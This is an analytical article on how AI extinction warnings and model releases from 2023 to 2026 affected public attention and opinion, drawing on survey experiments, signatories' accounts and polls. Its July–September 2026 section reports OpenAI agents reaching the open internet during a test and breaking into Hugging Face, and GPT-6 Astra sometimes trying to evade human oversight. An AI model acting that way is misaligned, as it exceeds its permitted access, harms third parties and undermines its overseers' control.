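The article on Hinton's March warning did poorly on both measures, although his warning in May became the year's most shared story about AI. Only 55 percent of the article's readers trusted its publisher, Fox News, while more than 80 percent of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*. The Observatory suggested that trust in the outlet explained much of the difference. That may be right, but the items also differed in length, format and argument.

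The groups were too small for a reliable ranking. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose in 48 percent of those who read Yudkowsky (24 people) and about 30 percent of those who saw a Fox News item (15 people). The margin of error on the difference is about 19 points.

A more serious problem is that the Observatory describes no control group. Participants named three possible causes of extinction, watched a professor warn about AI and then answered the same question again, so they could guess what the researchers were interested in. Some of the rise will reflect persuasion, some will come from participants being reminded to list AI, and some will come from politeness.

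In the Observatory's December 2022 round, a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning raised awareness considerably more than CNN's interview with Russell did in April. If that is right, a warning could affect people who had never heard of GPT-4, though ChatGPT was already out.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a longer warning in a similar way, by questioning the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study that measured his effect.

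Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent, a difference of two or three people. It had little room to rise, since nearly everyone who came to hear about human extinction already agreed. Strong agreement rose more clearly, from 73 to 85 percent.

The audience's average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent after the talk. Most people (54 of 89) did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This suggests that warnings affect newcomers most, and there were many more newcomers in the spring of 2023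 than in 2026. But 15 people is a very small sample, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk.

When researchers ask people whether they have changed their minds, they usually find much larger effects than when they record people's views before and after. In a pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, a post arguing for public campaigns, 79 percent of participants said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks.

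### Tests with a comparison

Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, report on what they call a small and scrappy survey for AI Impacts. The survey gave each of about 570 people one of eleven arguments and asked before and after how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was a kind of placebo that claimed to show that AI might threaten humanity but only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

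In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it. If the arguments had no effect, a gap that large between increases and decreases would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Participants found the music argument more compelling than most of the real ones, but only two arguments did worse at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

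The three studies that asked for a probability are close enough in their questions for a rough comparison.

| Study | What people saw | Number of people | Rise in average estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | 50 per item | 4 to 11 |
| Grace and Young | One short written argument | About 500 | 1.3 |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour-long event | 89 | 6.4 |

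All of these figures are changes within the same people, including Grace and Young's 1.3 points, which is not a difference from the placebo. The shortest material had the smallest effect, as one would expect if the amount of exposure matters. The Observatory's readers also saw named people in familiar outlets, while Grace and Young's saw anonymous text. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

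The best evidence on extinction warnings is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

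The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point while the rest did not change their rating. On a scale from 1 to 10, the June rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

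The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than extinction. Warnings about extinction seem less useful for getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective.

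Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found larger effects for warnings about jobs. In late 2024 they showed 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians either a statement by an invented politician or no statement. A pessimistic statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 percent, and a balanced statement raised it by 4 points.

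Battiston and colleagues also found that about 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3 percent followed the link and signed. If the same gap exists for extinction risk, a warning that raises stated concern may lead to very little action.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In Grace and Young's survey, the argument that experts were worried did worst at raising estimates. This is weak evidence against the idea that elite endorsements alarmed the public in 2023, because in AI Impacts' wording experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, while participants had started from an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. Many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were, and lowered their answers. The samples were also small, with 500 people spread over eleven arguments, or about 45 readers for each.

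Expert forecasts had weak effects on opinion in a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 Americans, telling some that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and telling a control group nothing about timing. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more credible. Support for policies such as retraining barely changed.

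Telling people about a scientific consensus can also increase their support for beneficial uses of AI, as two preregistered experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found. These results don't show whether the same method would raise fear of AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also tested warnings on experts. It randomly gave each of 111 AI experts one of four texts, which were passages by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, and a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. With about 28 people per text, the study could detect only a very large effect. The texts also differ in argument and vividness as well as author, so the design cannot isolate the effect of Russell's name.

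A researcher could measure the effect of an expert's name by showing everyone the same warning and attributing it to Hinton for some readers, to an unknown professor for others and to nobody for the rest. A reader of Grace and Young's post proposed something close to this, with Hinton, Bengio and Musk as the experts. None of the experiments above used this design, so they cannot show whether Hinton's reputation made his warning more persuasive.

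### Showing people what the systems can do

There are fewer experiments on capability releases. The closest is a 2025 study by Anelli and others, described by Battiston and colleagues, in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The video changed their support for restrictive measures, such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This suggests that a demonstration can change political views without a warning. But seeing a machine do one's own job is more personal than reading that GPT-4 passed a bar exam, and support for a tax is not comparable with an estimated probability of extinction.

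An experiment could test whether releases and warnings worked only in combination by showing one group a demonstration, one a warning, one both and one neither. If they did, the group that saw both should become more worried than the two separate effects added together would predict. Detecting a 4-point effect of a warning alone takes about 4,700 people in two groups, but detecting an extra 4-point effect from the combination takes about 19,000 in four. YouGov questioned more people than that on 3 April 2023, so the cost would not be prohibitive.

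### One reading and months of news

People in survey experiments read a warning because researchers pay them to, but most people never see a given article. If a warning raised concern by 5 points among its readers and one adult in five read it, national concern would rise by 1 point, which ordinary polls cannot detect. Support for a pause barely changed between April and June 2023, but a warning could still have moved its readers as much as any did in these experiments.

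Sustained news coverage can also have a larger effect than a single reading in an experiment. People who followed the news in spring 2023 encountered the subject repeatedly, from different outlets and then from friends, and one survey item cannot reproduce that. By 2024, Hoes and Gilardi's control group had lived through more than a year of such coverage, so their experiments measure what five more headlines add. The same headlines might have had a larger effect in 2022.

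It is unknown how long the effects last, because these studies mostly questioned people minutes after the warning, which the Observatory lists among its limitations. Real warnings also draw counterarguments. In Grace and Young's first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Yet mentioning the critics in YouGov's question made almost no difference to support for a pause.

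These experiments cannot measure whether a warning attracts attention, because everyone in the treated group has to look at it. A famous signatory may persuade readers no better than an unknown one but still matter a great deal if editors print the story and people open it because of the name.

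## Did GPT-4 prompt the warnings?

GPT-4 may have been one cause of the 2023 warnings, which were not assigned by researchers as they would be in an experiment. If Hinton or the signatories of the pause letter spoke out because of what GPT-4 could do, some of the attention their warnings drew was also an effect of its release.

### Three paths to attention

The release and the warnings could have raised attention in three ways, and all three could have operated at once:

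- **Direct:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 → people read and search about AI.
- **Through the warnings:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 → experts issue warnings → people read and search about AI.
- **Independent:** experts who have worried for years issue warnings → people read and search about AI.

In a simple model,

$$E = aR + u, \qquad Y = cR + bE + w$$

R is 1 if OpenAI releases GPT-4 and 0 if it does not, E is the number of prominent warnings and Y is the number of extra articles. The release prompts a warnings and brings in c articles directly, and each warning brings in b articles. The term u stands for warnings that would have come anyway, and w for everything else that affects coverage. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

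$$Y = (c + ab)R + bu + w$$

so the total effect of the release (c + ab) is its direct effect (c) plus its effect through the endorsements (ab). An analyst who adjusts for the warnings holds E fixed, which removes ab and leaves only c.

Suppose GPT-4's release leads directly to 100 extra articles and prompts two warnings, a third warning would have come anyway, and each warning leads to 60 articles. The total is 280 extra articles. Without GPT-4 there would have been 60, so the release accounts for 220, but an analyst who adjusts for the warnings would credit it with only 100. Without any warnings there would have been 100, so the warnings account for 180. Both 220 and 180 are correct, and they add up to 400 rather than 280 because each includes the 120 articles that needed both GPT-4 and a warning it prompted.

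Adjusting can even make the estimate of the direct effect wrong. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot may have both alarmed experts and made news itself. Adjusting would then attribute some of that news to the warnings, making b too large and c too small.

How much the adjustment hides depends on a, the number of warnings that would not have come without GPT-4. Nobody can measure a directly, but several of the people involved have explained when and why they decided to speak.

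### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's published letter must be later than GPT-4's release, because it uses the model as its threshold and cites both OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study of early experiments with it. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press called the letter a response to the release.

The campaign for signatures may have begun before GPT-4's release. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures, and collected their signatures, weeks before the letter was published. That would put the recruiting before the release if "weeks" means three or more, but the paper gives no date. The letter also criticizes a race between laboratories over "recent months", which fits ChatGPT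 and Bing better than a model that was about a week old.

The students emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong.

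They signed anyway, mainly because they thought companies were moving too fast and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on the letter to give it public impact. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), said that unexpected behavior was exciting in the early days but seemed less so once the world could use the system. He was objecting more to the public launch of such systems than to their abilities.

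Only about a quarter of those contacted took part, and they may have had stronger or more unusual opinions than the rest. The questionnaire covered why they signed, but not whether they would have signed before GPT-4.

### Two changes of mind

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post he wrote soon after signing the letter, Bengio says that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. He says machines could now pass for people in conversation and that, since ChatGPT, less cautious companies had gained a commercial advantage.

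Later in 2023, he said on The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers had expected something like the competence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. He now thought that a system smarter than people might arrive in as few as five years.

This is the clearest first-hand evidence that releases led to an endorsement, but it does not separate GPT-4's influence from ChatGPT's, since neither was public a year before the letter. Bengio also seems to have become more concerned about long-term risks after March. In the post he called harms to living people "much more tangible" than long-term risks, and said he disagreed with much of what others had written about long-term risks. Two months later he signed the extinction statement. On the radio he mentioned Auto-GPT, recent software that lets a chatbot pursue a goal by setting its own sub-goals, so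 a product newer than GPT-4 may have added to his concern.

Hinton gave different explanations for changing his mind within days. Ben Lazarus, who met him ten minutes after *The New York Times* announced his departure, reports in *The godfather of AI* (2023) that Hinton had always "kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, until PaLM, a Google language model, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. In a conference talk that Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* dates to two days after the *Times* article, Hinton said he had changed his mind over the last few months. In a machine transcript of that talk, Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he names GPT-4's performance as one of a couple of reasons.

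He described a puzzle he had given GPT-4. The rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint faded to white within a year. He wanted every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. He had not expected it to manage that kind of common-sense reasoning.

Another possible explanation for Geoffrey Hinton's warnings is his own research, rather than any product. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of personal notes by nbaradar, quotes him as saying that he changed his mind because of his research at Google. While trying to design analog language models that would use much less power, he came to appreciate the advantage of digital ones, whose many copies can share what each of them learns. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the possible superiority of digital intelligence had made him nervous at "the beginning of 2023",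 which, taken literally, is before GPT-4 came out.

These accounts are compatible, since Hinton could have worked out the advantage of digital copies on his own and then seen how capable it had already made PaLM and GPT-4. They also show that an expert's worry need not start with a public launch. Google had described PaLM, including its explanations of jokes, in April 2022. Hinton also spoke regularly to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and OpenAI's chief scientist, and may have had some idea of what GPT-4 could do before the public did.

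Hinton mostly changed his mind about how soon AI would surpass the human brain. In the headline of an earlier interview, U of T News' *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he had already said that it eventually would, but that understanding jokes could take time.

GPT-4 therefore played some part in what Hinton believed by May, but there is little sign that it determined when he left Google. He told Lazarus that he had considered his age, that his praise of Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there, and that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself to some extent. He might have retired that spring even without GPT-4, perhaps with a milder warning or none.

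### The extinction statement and private concern

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the May statement to concerns that people already had. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that he saw the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Hendrycks said it was a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such views. The center's website, quoted by Good Morning America, explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to make this easier.

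Hendrycks did not name the leaders, and as the organiser he had an interest in showing that support was wide. But some independent evidence supports his claim. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helped push for the statement, told O'Brien that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. He said that some scientists hesitated to speak because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or magical. The expert survey that Ezra Klein cited in his March column also shows that many researchers took the danger seriously before GPT-4.

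It is unclear whether the organisers began work on the statement before or after GPT-4's release. Roose reports that they first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed, but he gives no dates. Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was claiming that GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed such a danger and that the aim was to deal with the risks of later systems in advance. GPT-4 could still have prompted the statement, since a harmless system can persuade people that a dangerous one is closer.

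Hendrycks said that the organisers had deliberately avoided listing many interventions so that experts who disagreed about remedies could sign together. Critics suggested that the company heads had signed out of self-interest. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes one who called the statement "self-serving hype". If that is right, the products still led to the endorsements, but because the companies wanted to promote their products.

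### Earlier believers and recent converts

Another possible explanation is that the warnings came from people who had held these views for years and took the chance to be heard. The table sorts the signatories and organisers whose histories are known.

| Person | Part in the warnings | Position before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill McKibben, writer | Signed the extinction statement | Had warned about AI in a book two decades earlier |
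| Elon Musk | Signed the pause letter | Had long spoken about runaway AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | Signed the pause letter | Had helped to found the Future of Life Institute |
| Max Tegmark | Signed the pause letter; heads the institute | Had published *Life 3.0*, on the future of AI, in 2017 |
| Stuart Russell | Signed both | Had published *Human Compatible* in 2019 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Organised the extinction statement | Had co-written a paper on existential risk from AI in 2022 |
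| David Krueger | Helped to push for the extinction statement | Had met mockery for his concern |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed both | Had expected human-level AI in perhaps 50 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed the extinction statement | Had ignored the existential threat |

Of the nine signatories classified, seven were earlier believers and two, Bengio and Hinton, were recent converts. Nine cases are far too few to estimate the proportions among all the signatories. People who have written a book on the subject are also much easier to classify than laboratory employees who have never discussed it in public. Vardi and Baeza-Yates fit neither group, because they signed the letter without sharing the fears it expressed.

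Four of the seven earlier believers organised a warning, helped push for one or founded the institute behind one. The two converts had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and their names gave the warnings much of their scientific prestige. The rival reading is therefore largely right about who started the warnings, but it does not explain the signatures that made them most newsworthy.

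The earlier believers had already published books and the Asilomar principles, but these had drawn much less public response. In their case, the releases may have mattered mainly by giving each warning a larger audience. The simple model leaves out this effect because it treats b as fixed. In the invented example, suppose that the warning that was coming anyway would have led to only 20 articles without GPT-4, instead of 60. The release would then account for 260 of the 280 articles, although it did nothing to prompt that warning.

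Neither Bengio nor Hinton credited GPT-4 alone for his change of view. Bengio also named ChatGPT and Hinton named PaLM, so some of the effect that AI systems had on the public through these warnings began before GPT-4. An analyst who counts only what followed GPT-4's release on 14 March as an effect of AI releases would treat that part as unrelated to them.

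## What happened when a release or a warning came alone?

If the releases gave the 2023 warnings a larger audience, warnings from years without a striking release should have drawn less attention, and releases without famous warnings should have made people curious about AI but not especially afraid of it. Six cases from other years allow a rough check.

| Event | Nearest release or warning | What changed | How long it lasted |
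|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and an open letter on autonomous weapons, 2014–15 | No famous release | Musk's name became more common in British articles on AI and "existential risk", but the number of such articles in English did not climb until about 2017 | Unknown |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | GPT-5, eleven weeks earlier | The share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs barely moved between September 2025 and February 2026 | No effect found |
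| GPT-3, mid-2020 | A book on existential risk that spring | Americans still usually searched for OpenAI less than for Blockbuster Video | No lasting effect visible |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Few prominent warnings at first | Headlines about AI in 100 outlets rose from 748 in December to 2,716 in February | Still growing when GPT-4 came out |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Statement on superintelligence, eleven weeks later | The share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
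| A hacking incident, an employees' letter, GPT-6 Astra, a resignation and a chief executive's essay, July–September 2026 | All came together | Searches about extinction jumped, and the share who saw AI's effect on society as negative went from 36% to 39% | Too recent to tell |

These cases are few, and they were chosen with hindsight. People remember Hawking's warning partly because of what happened in 2023, and they forget warnings that left the news within a day. The rows of the table also measure different things. A headline count can more than triple in two months, but a poll figure of 44 percent cannot, so the table does not show which event had the largest effect. The events also rarely happened in isolation. The statement on superintelligence came eleven weeks after GPT-5, so a poll taken later could reflect either.

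### Hawking, Musk and the British press

The longest record of warnings without a release is Nerlich's survey of British newspapers. It covers roughly 200 articles published from October 2007, when *The Daily Telegraph* previewed a television series about the future, to June 2023. They averaged about one a month across the national press, and probably fewer in the early years.

Several of the early stories followed a news event, but not a new AI system. In 2012 it was the founding of a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. On 1 May 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek responded to the Hollywood film *Transcendence* by warning in *The Independent* against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The following year Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter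 asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which is a narrower worry than extinction.

The warnings did give journalists people to quote. From 2015, Musk's name appeared more often in the articles, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. But Nerlich dates the rise in English-language articles to around 2017 in her text and to after 2018 in her chart caption. She attributes it to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns about algorithms. On either date, the rise began at least a year and a half after the 2015 letter.

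An October 2017 article in the *Financial Times* combined an old warning with a new system. It recalled that Musk had compared advances in AI to summoning a demon, then reported that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go with no human input. When Musk and 115 other specialists asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that year, *The Guardian* added that people thought AI's destructive potential was distant. Reporters could say that more easily before ChatGPT's release.

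The delay may be weaker evidence than it looks that warnings need a capable system behind them, because Nerlich's search phrase, "existential risk", may have produced part of it. Hawking had said that full AI could "spell the end of the human race", and Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat", but an article that quoted only those words would not appear in her results. Musk was saying "existential risk" himself by July 2017, so some of the later rise could reflect the spread of the phrase. The burst of stories in 2014 and 2015 could also have been larger than her search shows.

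### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would far outperform people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The statement asked for much more than the 2023 pause letter had.

Polls offer only a weak test of the statement's effect. YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a share that had not changed significantly since September 2025. The statement came out between the two polls, but it was about loss of control, so it might have frightened people without changing their answers about jobs.

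SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey by YouGov from that same October, which found that 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Without an earlier wave for comparison, it is unclear whether people were responding to the statement or would have answered the same way that summer. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

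### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

GPT-3 was a large technical advance that the public hardly noticed. Nerlich's entry for 2020 discusses *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord rated the chance of catastrophe from AI above that from climate change, but it does not mention GPT-3. She was looking for mentions of existential risk, so the omission is weak evidence about coverage of the release. Search data from AI Impacts are better evidence, since interest in OpenAI stayed low until ChatGPT, though people curious about GPT-3 might have searched for the model instead.

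Access probably explains much of the difference between the two releases. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to developers, who had to apply. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on a later model from the same family and was open to anyone. The public's access to the technology had changed more than its underlying ability.

Coverage of ChatGPT also grew more slowly than its fame suggests, and became heavy only in the new year. A two-week event window from 30 November 2022 would have missed most of the growth, while a longer one would also have included the rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google.

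That coverage was largely about business, and searches about AI alignment did not clearly change. ChatGPT's release therefore fits the idea that a release alone raises attention to AI more than attention to extinction, although the surveys from that winter were too sparse to rule out a modest rise in fear.

### Three years of releases

Polls since 2023 show whether concern kept rising as companies released better models. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey in which Americans say whether AI does more harm than good.

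| Share who say AI does more harm than good | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | not reported | 31% | 39% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Between 2023 and 2025, while companies kept releasing stronger models, the national share fell by 9 points. So better models did not by themselves make Americans more negative about AI. Familiarity may have reassured some of them, and the warnings of 2023 may have faded.

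By 2026 the national share was back near its 2023 level, which hid a change in who held the view. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population. If 30 percent of them gave this answer in 2023 and 47 percent in 2026, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen from about 42 percent to about 37 percent.

The rise among young adults seems to have more to do with work than with extinction. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent, and the share who didn't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent. Gallup asked only once a year, so its figures don't show whether any particular release caused these changes.

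In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the release of GPT-5. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, and the share expecting more good fell by 4. The rise may therefore have come largely from people who previously had no opinion rather than from people who had expected more good.

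The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent over the same period. Answers to a similar YouGov question stayed level from September 2025 to February 2026. If opinion among Quinnipiac's respondents moved at the same times, most of the 14-point rise came either between April and September 2025, a period that included GPT-5's release, or in a few weeks in early 2026. But the two pollsters worded their questions differently, and there was much other AI news that summer.

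Only one of Quinnipiac's repeated questions about attitudes to AI goes back to 2023. It asks employed people how concerned they are that AI may make their jobs obsolete. On 24 May 2023, three weeks after the news of Hinton's departure, 24 percent were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026.

### July to September 2026

In 2026, visible damage by AI systems outside a laboratory joined releases and warnings as a driver of attention to AI risk. Portfolio's *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, reached the open internet during a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".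 Adevărul's *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them warned that people could soon lose control of AI unless governments regulated the race to superintelligence.

Three more events followed in ten days. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and acknowledged that the model sometimes tried to evade human oversight. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of new capabilities. Monthly data cannot separate these three events, though daily data might.

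Attention rose sharply after the resignation. Coxon's posts received more than 100 million views overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *AI ಲೋಕದಲ್ಲಿ ಭಾರಿ ತಲ್ಲಣ* (2026). These views are not comparable to the 88,000 engagements with the *New York Times* story on Hinton, because a view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen.

Coxon was not famous, so the response to his warning does not fit well with the theory that attention depends on the speaker's standing. Like Hinton, he had left his job to give a warning. Six weeks earlier, a thousand other employees in the industry had warned about loss of control, apparently with less effect on the public. In Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, Soares said that his own message "never broke containment until now". The filmmaker Daniel Roher had expected his March documentary on AI risk to have a bigger impact, but he began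 getting more calls about the dangers only in the week of the resignation. Congressman Josh Gottheimer took questions from parents at his daughter's hockey game that Thursday, two days before Amodei's essay appeared.

These stories suggest that people heard about the resignation before the essay could have reached them, but they do not isolate the resignation's effect. The article first ran in *The Wall Street Journal*, which had published Coxon's warning and so had a reason to see a large reaction to it. One interviewee, Rakesh Shah of a cybersecurity company, said the posts and the Hugging Face attack had together changed what customers were asking. GPT-6 Astra had also come out less than a week earlier.

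A warning may not need an incident behind it to draw attention. According to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a *New York Times* essay, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's warning "Something Big Is Happening" went viral about six months before Coxon's. The Hugging Face attack had not yet happened.

### What people searched for

The most dramatic search figure from September 2026 comes from Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, which reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August. Google Trends labels related searches "breakout" once they have grown by more than 5,000 percent, so the figure may be a threshold rather than a measurement. A rise that large also usually means that very few people had searched for the phrase before.

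Nibble, which makes a learning app, also reported that searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools had grown by more than 500 percent. Nibble sells lessons in practical knowledge, and people look up water tablets for many reasons. A historian working with the company suggested that some of the people searching might simply be tired of digital life.

Hungarian search data give a more useful comparison because they cover both the warnings and the products. Portfolio found that searches for "Hugging Face" climbed steeply in August and September. Searches for Amodei and for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became noticeable only in September. Searches for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini showed no clear jump, although GPT-6 Astra had come out in early September. Searches for the two executives were almost invisible when charted alongside those for the chatbots.

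This is nearly the reverse of the winter of 2022–23, when a product drove searches and people showed little interest in the dangers. This may be because ChatGPT's users no longer need a search engine to learn about a new version. The evidence also comes from a single small country, and Portfolio did not report searches for the name "Astra".

### What people told pollsters

Several polls repeated a question across some of the 2026 events. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two waves of one panel, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares answers from late 2024 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos series that began in March. Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*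 (2026).

| Question | Earlier wave | Later wave | Change (points) | 2026 events in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9% (17 February–20 March) | 39.5% (16 June–19 July) | −2.4 | Hugging Face attack, in the last days |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August) | +11 | Attack, employees' letter |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) | +3 | GPT-6 Astra, resignation, essay |
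| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 | All five |

The September warnings barely changed these general attitudes. The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277. Quinnipiac called its result little changed. Low awareness doesn't explain the small changes, because 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

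Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, and their answers about AI's overall impact moved by only 1.4 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by almost 12 points, from 49 to 61 percent. The panel could therefore detect a change in opinion, which makes the null result unusually informative about the first half of the year. Annenberg's fieldwork ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI, by its own account, found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the survey doesn't measure how the public reacted to rogue agents.

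Rutgers found a larger rise in anger, but over nearly two years. The rise could have happened at any time in that period, and people may be angry about data centres, layoffs or chatbots in schools.

Concern about extinction, by contrast, has split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. Alarm therefore did not spread through the whole public. Donald Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which may have kept concern among conservatives down. Two figures three years apart cannot show whether liberals became worried gradually or in a few weeks.

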